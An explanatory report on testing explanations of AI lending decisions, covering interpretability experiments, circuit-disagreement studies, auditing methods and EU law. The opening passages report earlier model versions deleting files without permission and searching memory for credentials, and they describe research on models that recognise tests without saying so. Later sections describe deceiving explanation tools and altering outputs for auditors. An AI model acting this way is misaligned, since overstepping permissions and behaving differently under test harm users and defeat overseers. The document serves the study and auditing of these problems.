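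Anthropic also investigated why earlier versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Researchers cut off real transcripts just before the action, steered the model and let it continue. Destructive actions became more common when they steered towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" and rarer when they steered towards "frustration" or "paranoia", apparently because the model then deliberated more before acting.

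In another case, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Strongly amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop and refuse, while suppressing the feature made it do the task by ordinary means. A regulator that treated the feature's activity as a simple measure of danger could therefore misjudge its effect. Only an experiment can show how the feature changes the output, because its name describes what it responds to.

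Anthropic had some success tracing aggressive behaviour to training data that had rewarded it. Tracing the changes in behaviour to particular internal features was much harder, partly because a feature's effects often changed during training. The training data better explained why the new version behaved worse than the old one.

Internal evidence has a clearer advantage when a model may behave differently under test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for signs in the model's internal activity that it had recognised a test without saying so, then studied whether suppressing those signs changed its behaviour. A similar experiment might show whether the lender's model treated test applications more leniently than real ones.

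Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports the same kind of monitoring. Both cards are the developer's own account, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments without the model's weights and features.

### A test of circuits as evidence

Providers of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act have to file technical documentation about how their systems work. A provider could include a description of a circuit, but it would be of little use if another competent analyst would have described a different one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often that would happen.

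The study used GPT-2 small, an old language model with 12 layers, and a task that researchers have studied closely. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The model has 32,491 connections that could belong to a circuit, and an analyst has to make several choices to find the relevant ones.

| Choice | Options that worked |
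|---|---|
| How to score the connections | 6 |
| What to put in place of a removed connection's activity | 7 |
| How to alter the sentence for comparison, where the replacement activity requires it | 4 |
| How to measure the circuit's performance | 4 |
| How strict a threshold to apply | 3 |
| Which version of the prompt to use | 2 |
| Which random sample of sentences to test | 5 |

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. A seventh way of scoring connections crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279, no circuit met the threshold. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into the kind of statement a provider might file, describing where in the model the behaviour mainly took place and how widely it was spread.

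| Statement | Share of the 7,561 |
|---|---|
| Early layers, widely spread | 41.1% |
| Late layers, few parts | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderately spread | 8.7% |
| Late layers, widely spread | 6.5% |
| Early layers, few parts | 6.3% |
| Early layers, moderately spread | 0.5% |
| Middle layers, any spread | 8.5% |

The two most common statements contradict each other. One analyst would tell the authority that the behaviour comes from the early layers, and another, using equally defensible settings, would say it comes from the late layers.

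Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two combinations chosen at random give different statements. It is almost exactly one minus the sum of the squared shares of all nine statements (the last row of the table combines three). The squares add up to 0.268, so the flip rate is 73.2%. The highest possible flip rate with nine statements is about 89%.

Mahale also proposes a criterion for whether a statement is fit to file. The provider lists every combination of settings that a competent analyst could defend, runs them all and reports the share that supports the most common statement. If the authority tolerates 20% disagreement, for example, that share must be at least 80%, about twice the 41.1% that the study found. A simpler, two-way statement designed for people affected by a decision reached only 72.9%.

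The criterion spares an authority from deciding which settings are correct. But a provider could improve its score by listing only settings whose results agree, so someone else would have to approve the list beforehand. Agreement would not prove a statement true, since all the methods could share a fault.

#### How much depends on the size of the circuit

Some of the disagreement came from comparing small circuits with large ones.

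| Circuits compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Those judged by the same performance measure | 59.4% |
| Those of the same size | 27.5% |
| Those of the same size, with spread left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, for comparison | 42.3% |

Among circuits of equal size, those the methods found were more consistent than random ones, so they carried information about the model. A standard that fixed circuit size would therefore remove much of the disagreement, more than fixing any one of the analyst's choices would.

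The 27.5% figure understates the problem a little, however. More than a third of the circuits had at least 5,000 connections, and at each of those sizes every circuit gave the same statement, probably because circuits that large include most of the model's parts. For circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, which are small enough to be of much use as explanations, Mahale's counts imply a flip rate of about 45% among circuits of the same size.

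In this study, the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections, and the circuits succeeded on the same sentences barely more often than chance would predict. Their agreement scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These results weaken one possible defence, that the circuits only looked different and did the same job, although Mahale cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which structurally different circuits did carry out the same computation.

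The results cover one small model and one task, and Mahale does not claim that they apply to larger models. Mahale planned to repeat the study on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper appeared. The threshold also removed some combinations much more often than others, so one of the four performance measures accounts for 52% of the results instead of the intended 25%. An authority would care more about whether a circuit relied on an applicant's debts or her neighbourhood than about which layers it used, and the study does not show how stable that kind of statement would be in a lending model.

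### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with better settings, analysts may find different circuits, because there may be no single correct one. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that a behaviour can have more than one explanation that meets the field's own criteria, and Mahale starts from this result.

Redundancy is one way this can happen. Suppose two groups of neurons in the lender's model, A and B, each pass on the information that a debt ratio is above 40%, and either is enough for refusal. An analyst who removes A first finds that the model still refuses, discards A and reports a circuit that runs through B, while an analyst who starts with B reports one that runs through A. Each circuit reproduces the refusal on its own, so both analysts can show a successful test. As with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, a tester has to remove both groups together to see that they matter.

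Researchers have already disagreed in this way. Mahale cites Lan and colleagues, who describe two papers with conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third that found both partly correct.

Higher-level explanations may be more stable. Hu and colleagues cite findings that the overall method a model uses can stay much the same during training and across model sizes while the parts that carry it out change. Individual features can also differ between autoencoders while the broader patterns they belong to remain reproducible. Like Yablo's test, this favours an explanation such as "the model compares debt with income" over a list of the connections involved.

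### Standard methods and better tools

Barez and colleagues describe the weaknesses of this research as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". They want a common standard of evaluation with five parts:

- whether a method's scores match the effects of real interventions
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- whether the result survives changes of random start, settings and wording
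- whether the parts it names are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether people can understand and use it

Such a standard would make filings easier to compare and weak ones easier to reject, but it would not by itself identify the right circuit. If the Federal Reserve had allowed lenders to use only one of its two comparison groups, refusal letters would have become more consistent, but the other comparison would have been just as accurate. Mahale's results also suggest that a standard would have to specify several choices together, since agreeing on the performance measure alone still left a flip rate of 59.4%.

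Other researchers are trying to make the models themselves easier to explain. Gao and colleagues trained models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron receives input from only a few others. The circuits in these models are much smaller, and tests confirmed that they are necessary and sufficient for the behaviours studied. But the models need much more computing power to train and perform worse than ordinary models of the same size. Larger sparse models reduce this penalty, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult, and commercial language models have billions.

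A related approach fine-tunes a model together with its sparse autoencoder and keeps the feature directions well apart. Each pattern of activity then has only one description, so a self-employed applicant would no longer be confused with one who has debts and a new job. The explanation would apply only to the modified model, so the vendor would have to supply that version to the lender. Like Rudin's proposal to use scorecards, both approaches require a developer to choose an explainable model at the start.

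For an ordinary model, a provider could file a narrower claim than one about a whole circuit. It might report, for example, that suppressing the "overstretched borrower" feature reversed 80 of 100 refusals just above the limit, while suppressing random features equally strongly reversed three. An analyst with the model's weights and the feature's definition could repeat that test without finding the same circuit.

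## How a regulator can test an explanation

A regulator can test the claim about the "overstretched borrower" feature because the claim includes a prediction of what will happen when someone suppresses the feature. Regulators can test explanations at every other level in the same way. If an explanation names a real cause, someone who reads it should be able to predict what the system will do when that cause changes.

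### Predicting the effect of a change

Suppose the lender tells the authority that its model refuses people because their debt ratios are above 40%, and that length of employment makes no difference. The authority could test this in five steps.

1. Fix the claim. Before anyone runs the model, the authority writes down the explanation, the version of the system, the number of cases and the score that would count as a failure. Otherwise the lender could decide afterwards that "above 40%" had only meant "roughly 40%, for most people".
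2. Draw the cases. The authority, not the lender, picks 200 refused applications from the files. It lowers the debt ratio in 100 of them, to 40% or less in 48 cases and to a figure still above 40% in 52. In the other 100, it lengthens the applicant's employment.
3. Predict. Someone who has the explanation but cannot run the model writes down which refusals will flip to approvals. Here the explanation implies that the 48 will flip and the other 152 will not.
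4. Make the changes. The tester runs the original and altered versions of each application several times and takes the majority recommendation. Everything else stays the same, apart from figures that have to move with the debt ratio, such as monthly payments.
5. Score the predictions.

| | Decision flipped | Decision stayed the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation predicted a flip | 42 | 6 | 48 |
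| Explanation predicted no flip | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The explanation was right in 186 of the 200 cases (93%), but always predicting "no change" would have been right in 150 (75%). The other two scores are more informative. The explanation correctly predicted 42 of the 50 flips (84%), and 42 of its 48 predicted flips were real (87.5%).

An applicant would care most about the 87.5%, since it means one in eight people who cut their debts to 40% on the lender's advice would be refused again, perhaps because of missed payments. An authority would look at the eight flips that the explanation failed to predict. If seven of them came from longer employment, the lender was wrong to say that employment made no difference. With only 50 flips in the sample, the 84% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the authority might want more cases before accusing anyone.

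The choice of test cases can determine the result. If the authority had lowered every ratio by only one point, hardly any decisions would have flipped and almost any explanation would have scored well. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) warn that changing only one fact at a time misses interactions, and that edits can produce unrealistic cases. The researchers used pairs of real records that differed in at most two characteristics.

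They also use a stricter baseline than "no change". One set of predictions comes from a reader who sees the case and the decision but no explanation, and another from a reader who sees the explanation as well. If *a*₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation produced. Most people would guess without help that lower debts make approval more likely. If such a reader got 85% right without the explanation, the lender's explanation would score (93 − 85) / (100 − 85), or 53%. Against the 75% baseline, it would score 72%.

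Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 language models' explanations of their own answers, using 7,000 pairs of cases and five other models as predictors. The explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in predictions, leaving most of the errors in place. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

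Self-explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. This seems to conflict with the finding by Karvonen and colleagues that models had no special access to their own reasons, and whether they have such access is still unresolved. A regulator does not need to settle this, because the test scores an explanation the same way whoever wrote it.

The test has a loophole, because a long enough explanation can predict almost anything. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra describe 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Its descriptions accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, but they had a median of 128 terms, and Liu and Yang concede that no clinician could read one at a glance. The authority should therefore set a maximum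 length when it fixes the claim.

### Why untested explanations are weak evidence

Standard explanation tools often give different answers, which is a problem for an authority that accepts a tool's output instead of running the test. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen tools disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the model's prediction according to one tool and against it according to another.

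The team then compared six tools, including SHAP and LIME, on four datasets. LIME explains a decision by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour on similar cases. The tools disagreed more about German credit records, which have 20 input factors, than about criminal records, which have seven. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or did not know how to settle them.

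The problem persists in newer studies. In the credit models of *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important factors but not on their order. LIME ranked home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh, so a refusal letter limited to four reasons could include it or leave it out depending on the software. The way a lender records a fact can also change the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact ages with age bands without changing the model. In 45–94% of cases, depending on the set-up, SHAP's figure for age changed considerably although the predicted class did not.

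Some disagreement between explanations is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that tools often calculate different quantities, and when they do, their results need not match. Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction and found that 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of their top three factors. Both explanations may be accurate, so a lender cannot use a simple model's explanation for a complex model just because the two reach the same decision.

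An authority still has to decide which tool to trust. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves. Running the model repeatedly can do better once the question is stated precisely, and the prediction test uses this approach.

### Explanations designed to mislead

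Honest lenders face these disagreements too, but a dishonest one can exploit them or even build a model to fool the tools. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender, yet LIME and SHAP usually identified an innocent factor as the main reason. The deception worked because both tools test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones.

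According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a company can disguise an unfair model even when the public can see its predictions, as long as the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations. The company may not need to falsify anything. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that a refusal often has many valid counterfactual explanations, so a provider can choose one that avoids a sensitive characteristic. For example, a lender could truthfully tell an applicant that a lower debt ratio would have led to approval, without mentioning that a different neighbourhood would have too.

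A prediction test on the neighbourhood would expose that omission, unless the system treats the tester's cases differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites work on providers that alter a model's outputs for auditors, and a 2020 study of Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. A regulator can make such different treatment harder by sending altered applications through the ordinary channel, mixed with real ones, and by checking that the system's decisions on unaltered files match the lender's records. It can also compare the system's answers with what it already knows about lending, a defence that *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) explores.

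Regulators can test an explanation better by submitting their own test cases than by collecting refusal letters. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied an auditor who sees a random sample of decisions with their explanations but cannot choose the cases. They proved that the auditor can need an enormous number of cases when each explanation covers only a narrow group. If an explanation applies to one applicant in 100,000, a pool of 20,000 letters will probably contain nobody else to check it against. The proof covers tools such as LIME but not SHAP. A regulator that can alter an application and resubmit it avoids much of this difficulty, because it can create the similar cases it needs.

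### The access each test needs

The five steps stay the same at every level of detail, but the change in step four requires different access.

| What the explanation names | Change the tester makes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the case | Edit the application | Queries to the lender's system |
| Loan officer's decision | Give officers the same files with the recommendation reversed | Past files and the officers' time |
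| Result from an agent's tool | Correct the figure and rerun from that step | Queries and the run record |
| System prompt | Replace an instruction | Queries, the full assembled prompt and permission to edit it |
| Training data or fine-tuning choice | Retrain without the suspect files or with another setting | Training files, settings and the starting model |
| Internal feature, circuit or neurons | Suppress it during the run | Weights, or an interface that lets the tester alter internal activity |

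Most outside auditors of advanced models have only been able to send queries. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries are not enough. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so queries can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent. Queries also don't let an auditor study the parts of a system separately, for example to distinguish the lender's model from a fixed rule that runs after it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The paper therefore recommends access to weights for demanding audits, together with documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

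An experiment in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) supports this view. The researchers asked language models to rate 1,000 German loan applicants. When they changed the stated gender, Llama-3.1-8B's average rating moved by less than one percentage point. When they removed it and shifted the model's internal representation of gender instead, they measured a bias of about 5% against men. That figure measures how strongly the model can react to gender, not how many applicants it treated differently, but it would give a regulator good reason to test applications with less obvious clues to gender.

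Internal tests are uncertain too. Cyberey and colleagues used two versions of the internal test to measure one legal model's racial bias in a mock criminal trial. Both found bias against Black defendants, but one score was four times the other. The query tests did worse because they disagreed about which group the model favoured.

Other recent results favour queries. Liu and Yang planted one fault in each of 24 stroke models, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. GPT-6 Astra found the fault in 69 of 72 attempts, though it could only request predictions. Adding access to the weights of two neural networks without planted faults hardly improved its descriptions of them. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looked for models trained on deliberately corrupted data and found that using internal states worked no better than comparing the models' outputs before and after fine-tuning. Karvonen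 and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools for reading a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, and none helped it predict the effect of editing a prompt. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the link between them.

These studies show that an authority gains little from access to weights if its question concerns a fact in the application and it has no reason to suspect concealment. They do not refute Casper and colleagues, because the tests were limited. The stroke models had 25 input factors, and the prompt told the auditor which kinds of fault to look for. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor alter the internal activity, and they chose behaviours that a change to the prompt could explain. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for any informative audit, because they provide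 evidence about the actual system. An authority needs deeper access when the explanation names something that queries cannot change, or when the authority needs assurance that a hidden fault is absent.

### Cost, security and expertise

Testing facts about cases is cheap. With 20 runs of each version, the 200-case test takes 8,000 runs, which would cost $80 at one cent each. Retraining costs far more, and deep access to a general-purpose model also takes the developer's staff time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside organisations had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, too little time for most of the work that access to a model's weights makes possible.

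Developers also worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues accept that an auditor could work out details of a model's design from its output probabilities, or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access to internals and training data is still rare and depends on the developer's consent. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or having them work in a secure room on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Interfaces that are both flexible and secure still need development, so for now an on-site visit is more realistic for a serious case.

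The shortage of expertise is harder to fix. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that bank regulators have trouble hiring and are building their own AI agents. Such agents could propose explanations to test, but their findings would also need checking. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra reported many problems besides the planted ones, and 60% of those a program could check failed. Most of the failures described real but tiny effects, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

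A regulator can also divide the work. Its staff choose the cases, collect the predictions and count the results, which requires care but no knowledge of neural networks. The vendor's engineers retrain the model or suppress the internal feature, while an independent specialist checks that they make only the agreed change.

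## European rules for high-risk systems and automated decisions

European law similarly divides the work of checking an explanation. The person affected is entitled to an account she can understand, while an authority or court can examine material that she may never see. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), which interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

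### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too weak. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company argued in court that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

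The company lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data, and the court found that this did not let her understand how it had calculated her score. The company still gave her no further information, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, accepted that.

When CK took the matter to Vienna's administrative court, the judges noticed that the company's explanation did not seem to describe the calculation that had led to her being refused the contract. The information she had received showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

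The Viennese court asked an expert what CK would need in order to understand and check her score, then referred the case to the Court of Justice.

| What the expert said CK should receive | What the Court of Justice decided |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex | She must be able to tell which data the system used, and has a separate right to check that they are correct |
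| The mathematical formula | A complex formula is not enough by itself |
| The value she received for each factor | The ruling neither requires nor excludes this |
| The ranges within which different data receive the same value | It may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result |
| A list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule | If the list contains other people's data or trade secrets, the authority or court decides what she may see |

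The expert's list suits a scorecard. With the formula, her values and the ranges, CK could recalculate her score by hand and see which changes would have raised it. The other scores could show whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone. The list would work badly for the lender's language model, whose "formula" contains billions of weights.

### What the Court required

The Court held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". Scholars had disputed this for years. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed, partly because the GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in its non-binding preamble. The Court based the right on Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It said that people cannot effectively use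 their Article 22 right to contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

The explanation has to cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet would have to describe how the real assessment reached its result and, if the Austrian court confirmed the mismatch, explain why that result differed from the one it had given CK.

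A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough to meet the standard. But a company with a complex system must still give an explanation. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The suggestion concerned profiling like CK's, so the ruling does not establish that a counterfactual explanation is always enough.

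The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a business secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Even if CK never receives the formula, a judge could therefore use it to check what the company told her.

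The ruling does not mention system prompts or training data. In the lender's case, the sentence "Take a cautious view of existing debt" could well count as a principle that the lender applied to the applicant's data, and it is already in plain language. The 3,000 recession files are less likely to count, because they explain why the limit is 40%, and the applicant can contest her refusal without knowing that. A list of neurons would fail for the same reason as a formula.

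### Counterfactual explanations and their critics

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a 2017 legal paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposed telling people what would have changed the result. They wanted an explanation to help people understand a decision, contest it and see what they could change to get a better one. They argued that a company could provide all this without revealing how its model works.

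Their method looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that produces the desired outcome. It searches for altered data *x*′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered data *x*′, and *y*′ is the output she wants. The first term penalises altered data that miss the desired output, and the method raises λ until the miss is small enough. The second term, *d*, measures how far the altered data are from her own. The three authors suggest dividing the change in each input factor by that factor's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance between an applicant's value and the group's median.

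Suppose an applicant with a debt ratio of 47% asks to borrow €20,000. The model would approve her if her ratio were 40%, or if she asked for €14,000.

| Change | Size of change | Typical distance from the middle | Distance *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower debt ratio | 7 points | 7 points | 1.0 |
| Smaller loan | €6,000 | €4,000 | 1.5 |

The lender would tell her about the debt ratio, because that change is smaller. If the lender measured the spread among a more varied group of customers, the typical distance for loan amounts might be €10,000. The smaller loan would then have a distance of 0.6, and the lender would tell her to borrow less. Both statements are true, but the comparison group determines which one she reads, just as it determines which main reasons appear in an American refusal letter.

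Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan criticised this approach in 2020. Distances calculated from data are a poor measure of how hard a change is in real life. For example, €6,000 less means a cheaper car for one applicant and no car for another. A change that helps with one lender may also hurt the applicant elsewhere, and the model may have changed by the time she reapplies. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues added in 2021 that changes have side effects. Someone who moves to a better-paid job also resets her length of employment to zero, and a method that alters only income would miss this.

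These objections are strongest when counterfactuals are used as advice. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal mainly needs to know what it depended on, so it matters less whether the change is easy to make. A more serious problem for her is that the lender can choose the true statements that suit it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell themselves accept that counterfactuals do not supply the statistical evidence needed to show discrimination.

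A court or authority could reduce the problem by asking the lender to include the figures it used, so that the applicant could check them, and to list every factor that alone could have reversed the decision. Neither addition would require access to the model's internals.

### The AI Act by asker

The GDPR right covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In the lender's case, a loan officer confirms each recommendation, so the lender could argue that the right does not apply. The Court had already limited this argument in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. The right probably still applies if the officer approves recommendations in 40 seconds, but it might not if the officer studies the file and sometimes disagrees.

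The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers both situations. Its strict requirements apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), a law firm's overview, notes that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The software vendor is the provider, because it develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the lender is the deployer.

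The Act gives each asker something different.

| Provision | Who receives the information | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Whether to give figures or say what would have changed the outcome |
| Article 13 | The deployer | Accuracy, limits and, "where applicable", information that helps to explain outputs | What kind of cause an explanation should name |
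| Article 14(4)(c) | The human overseer | Whatever she needs to interpret outputs correctly | How anyone checks that she can |
| Annex IV | The authority | General logic, design choices, what the system optimises for and where its data came from | Whether "logic" includes the model's internals |
| Article 74(12) | The authority | Documentation and the training, validation and testing datasets | Whether this includes a base model's original text |
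| Article 74(13) | The authority | Source code, after other checks fail | Whether weights count as source code |

None of these provisions mentions system prompts, internal features or circuits. Annex IV comes closest in the Act to specifying a level of detail, by requiring information about training data and design choices.

### Article 86 and the refused applicant

*Article 86*, in the Commission's online AI Act Service Desk edition, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as lending, recruitment and education. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Medical devices mostly fall under a different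 annex, so a patient whose doctor relied on an X-ray tool would generally have no right under this article.

The lender might write to the applicant: "Our software recommended refusal and a loan officer confirmed it. The main reason was your debt ratio of 47%. If it had been 40% or less, with everything else the same, the software would have recommended approval." The letter states the system's role and gives a reason the applicant can check and contest. It also gives more detail than an American letter that lists only "debt ratio".

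The lender would have to ask the officer too. If he had refused her because a letter from her employer looked false, that would be a main element of the decision, and no test of the model could reveal it.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a fully automated refusal falls mainly under the GDPR. For consumer loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive may be more important than either. When a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, the directive gives people a right to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, and to a review by a person. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. The directive does not generally cover mortgages, so Article 86 could still fill a gap there.

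#### How much Article 86 should require

BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, argues for a demanding reading of the right to explanation in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (January 2026). It says consumers should learn the system's purpose, the specific data it used and how those data led to the outcome. They should also learn enough to recognise a breach of the Act, such as biased training data, poor validation or a lack of real human oversight, so that they can complain to an authority under Article 85.

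BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have to give its reasons within a short time limit. BEUC asks for official guidelines on these points, and for new legislation if the guidelines prove too weak.

The first part of BEUC's list fits the wording of Article 86 well. The second part would be hard to satisfy in a letter about one refusal, because the lender may not know whether the vendor's data were biased, and any bias would be visible only across many applicants. BEUC supports its reading by citing the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what a person needs to see depends on the right she wants to exercise. To correct errors she needs to see them, and to exercise a right against discrimination she needs to see the factors behind the decision. The mortgage experiment suggests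 that even seeing the factors in one refusal would not be enough to identify discrimination.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that individuals can police algorithms if the law gives them enough information. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise. This is a good reason to keep the applicant's explanation short and to send suspicions about bias to an authority, but she should still get an explanation, since she may be the only person who knows that the car loan is paid off.

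Other scholars expect judges to fill in the details. Ljubiša Metikoš and Jef Ausloos, who studied disputes over the GDPR right in several countries, argue that those cases can guide the interpretation of Article 86. BEUC agrees, pointing out that the two laws use nearly the same words. But the GDPR requires information about the logic involved, while Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. A court could therefore reasonably accept less information about the model and ask for more about the officer.

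Companies have an interest in a narrow reading. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying anything further, and other firms could make the same argument under Article 86. That argument is weaker after the Court's ruling, at least for short counterfactual explanations. Telling one applicant that a ratio of 40% would have been enough reveals little about how the lender decides. Thousands of applicants could reconstruct part of the lender's credit policy by comparing their letters, but that hardly justifies telling each of them nothing. A more practical objection is that the lender cannot explain a model it bought from someone else, but it can still rerun the application with different figures without the vendor's help.

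Enforcement is uneven. The Act sets maximum fines for a list of breaches that does not include breaches of Article 86, so the penalty for a lender that ignores a request for an explanation depends on national law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets the Commission's AI Office fine companies for breaches outside the list, but only for systems the AI Office itself supervises. Most of the systems that banks provide are excluded.

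### What the vendor owes the lender and its officers

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and the human oversight it needs. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups and relevant facts about the training data.

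This is mostly a global explanation, like the file that an American manufacturer submits for a medical device. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable". A vendor could read this to mean that the instructions can skip the subject if the system has no such ability. The lender would then have to answer applicants under Article 86 using only its own tests.

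Under Article 14(4)(c), the loan officer must be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". All of Article 14(4) applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not specify whether the tool should show input factors, similar past cases or internal features, and it does not require evidence that the tool works. In the trials with clinicians, explanations often made people more willing to accept advice without making them better at catching errors. Article 14 separately warns about automation bias, so a vendor that took both provisions seriously would test its tool on loan officers, as Jabbour's team tested heat maps on clinicians.

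#### Who answers for the system prompt

The lender's sentence about debt makes it less clear who is responsible. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

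If the vendor expected lenders to add their own instructions and tested the system with a range of them, the added sentence is probably not a substantial modification. This is less certain if the vendor tested only its own prompt, because a sentence that can change most of the recommendations on one application could easily affect the accuracy figures in the vendor's instructions. The vendor and the lender could avoid the dispute by recording in advance which parts of the prompt the lender may change.

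The Omnibus also strengthened the duty to share information along the supply chain. When another company takes over as provider, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and give targeted access for testing. An original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. For example, a firm that sells a general office assistant could put such a clause in its terms, and would not have to give that help to a lender that used the assistant to screen loans anyway.

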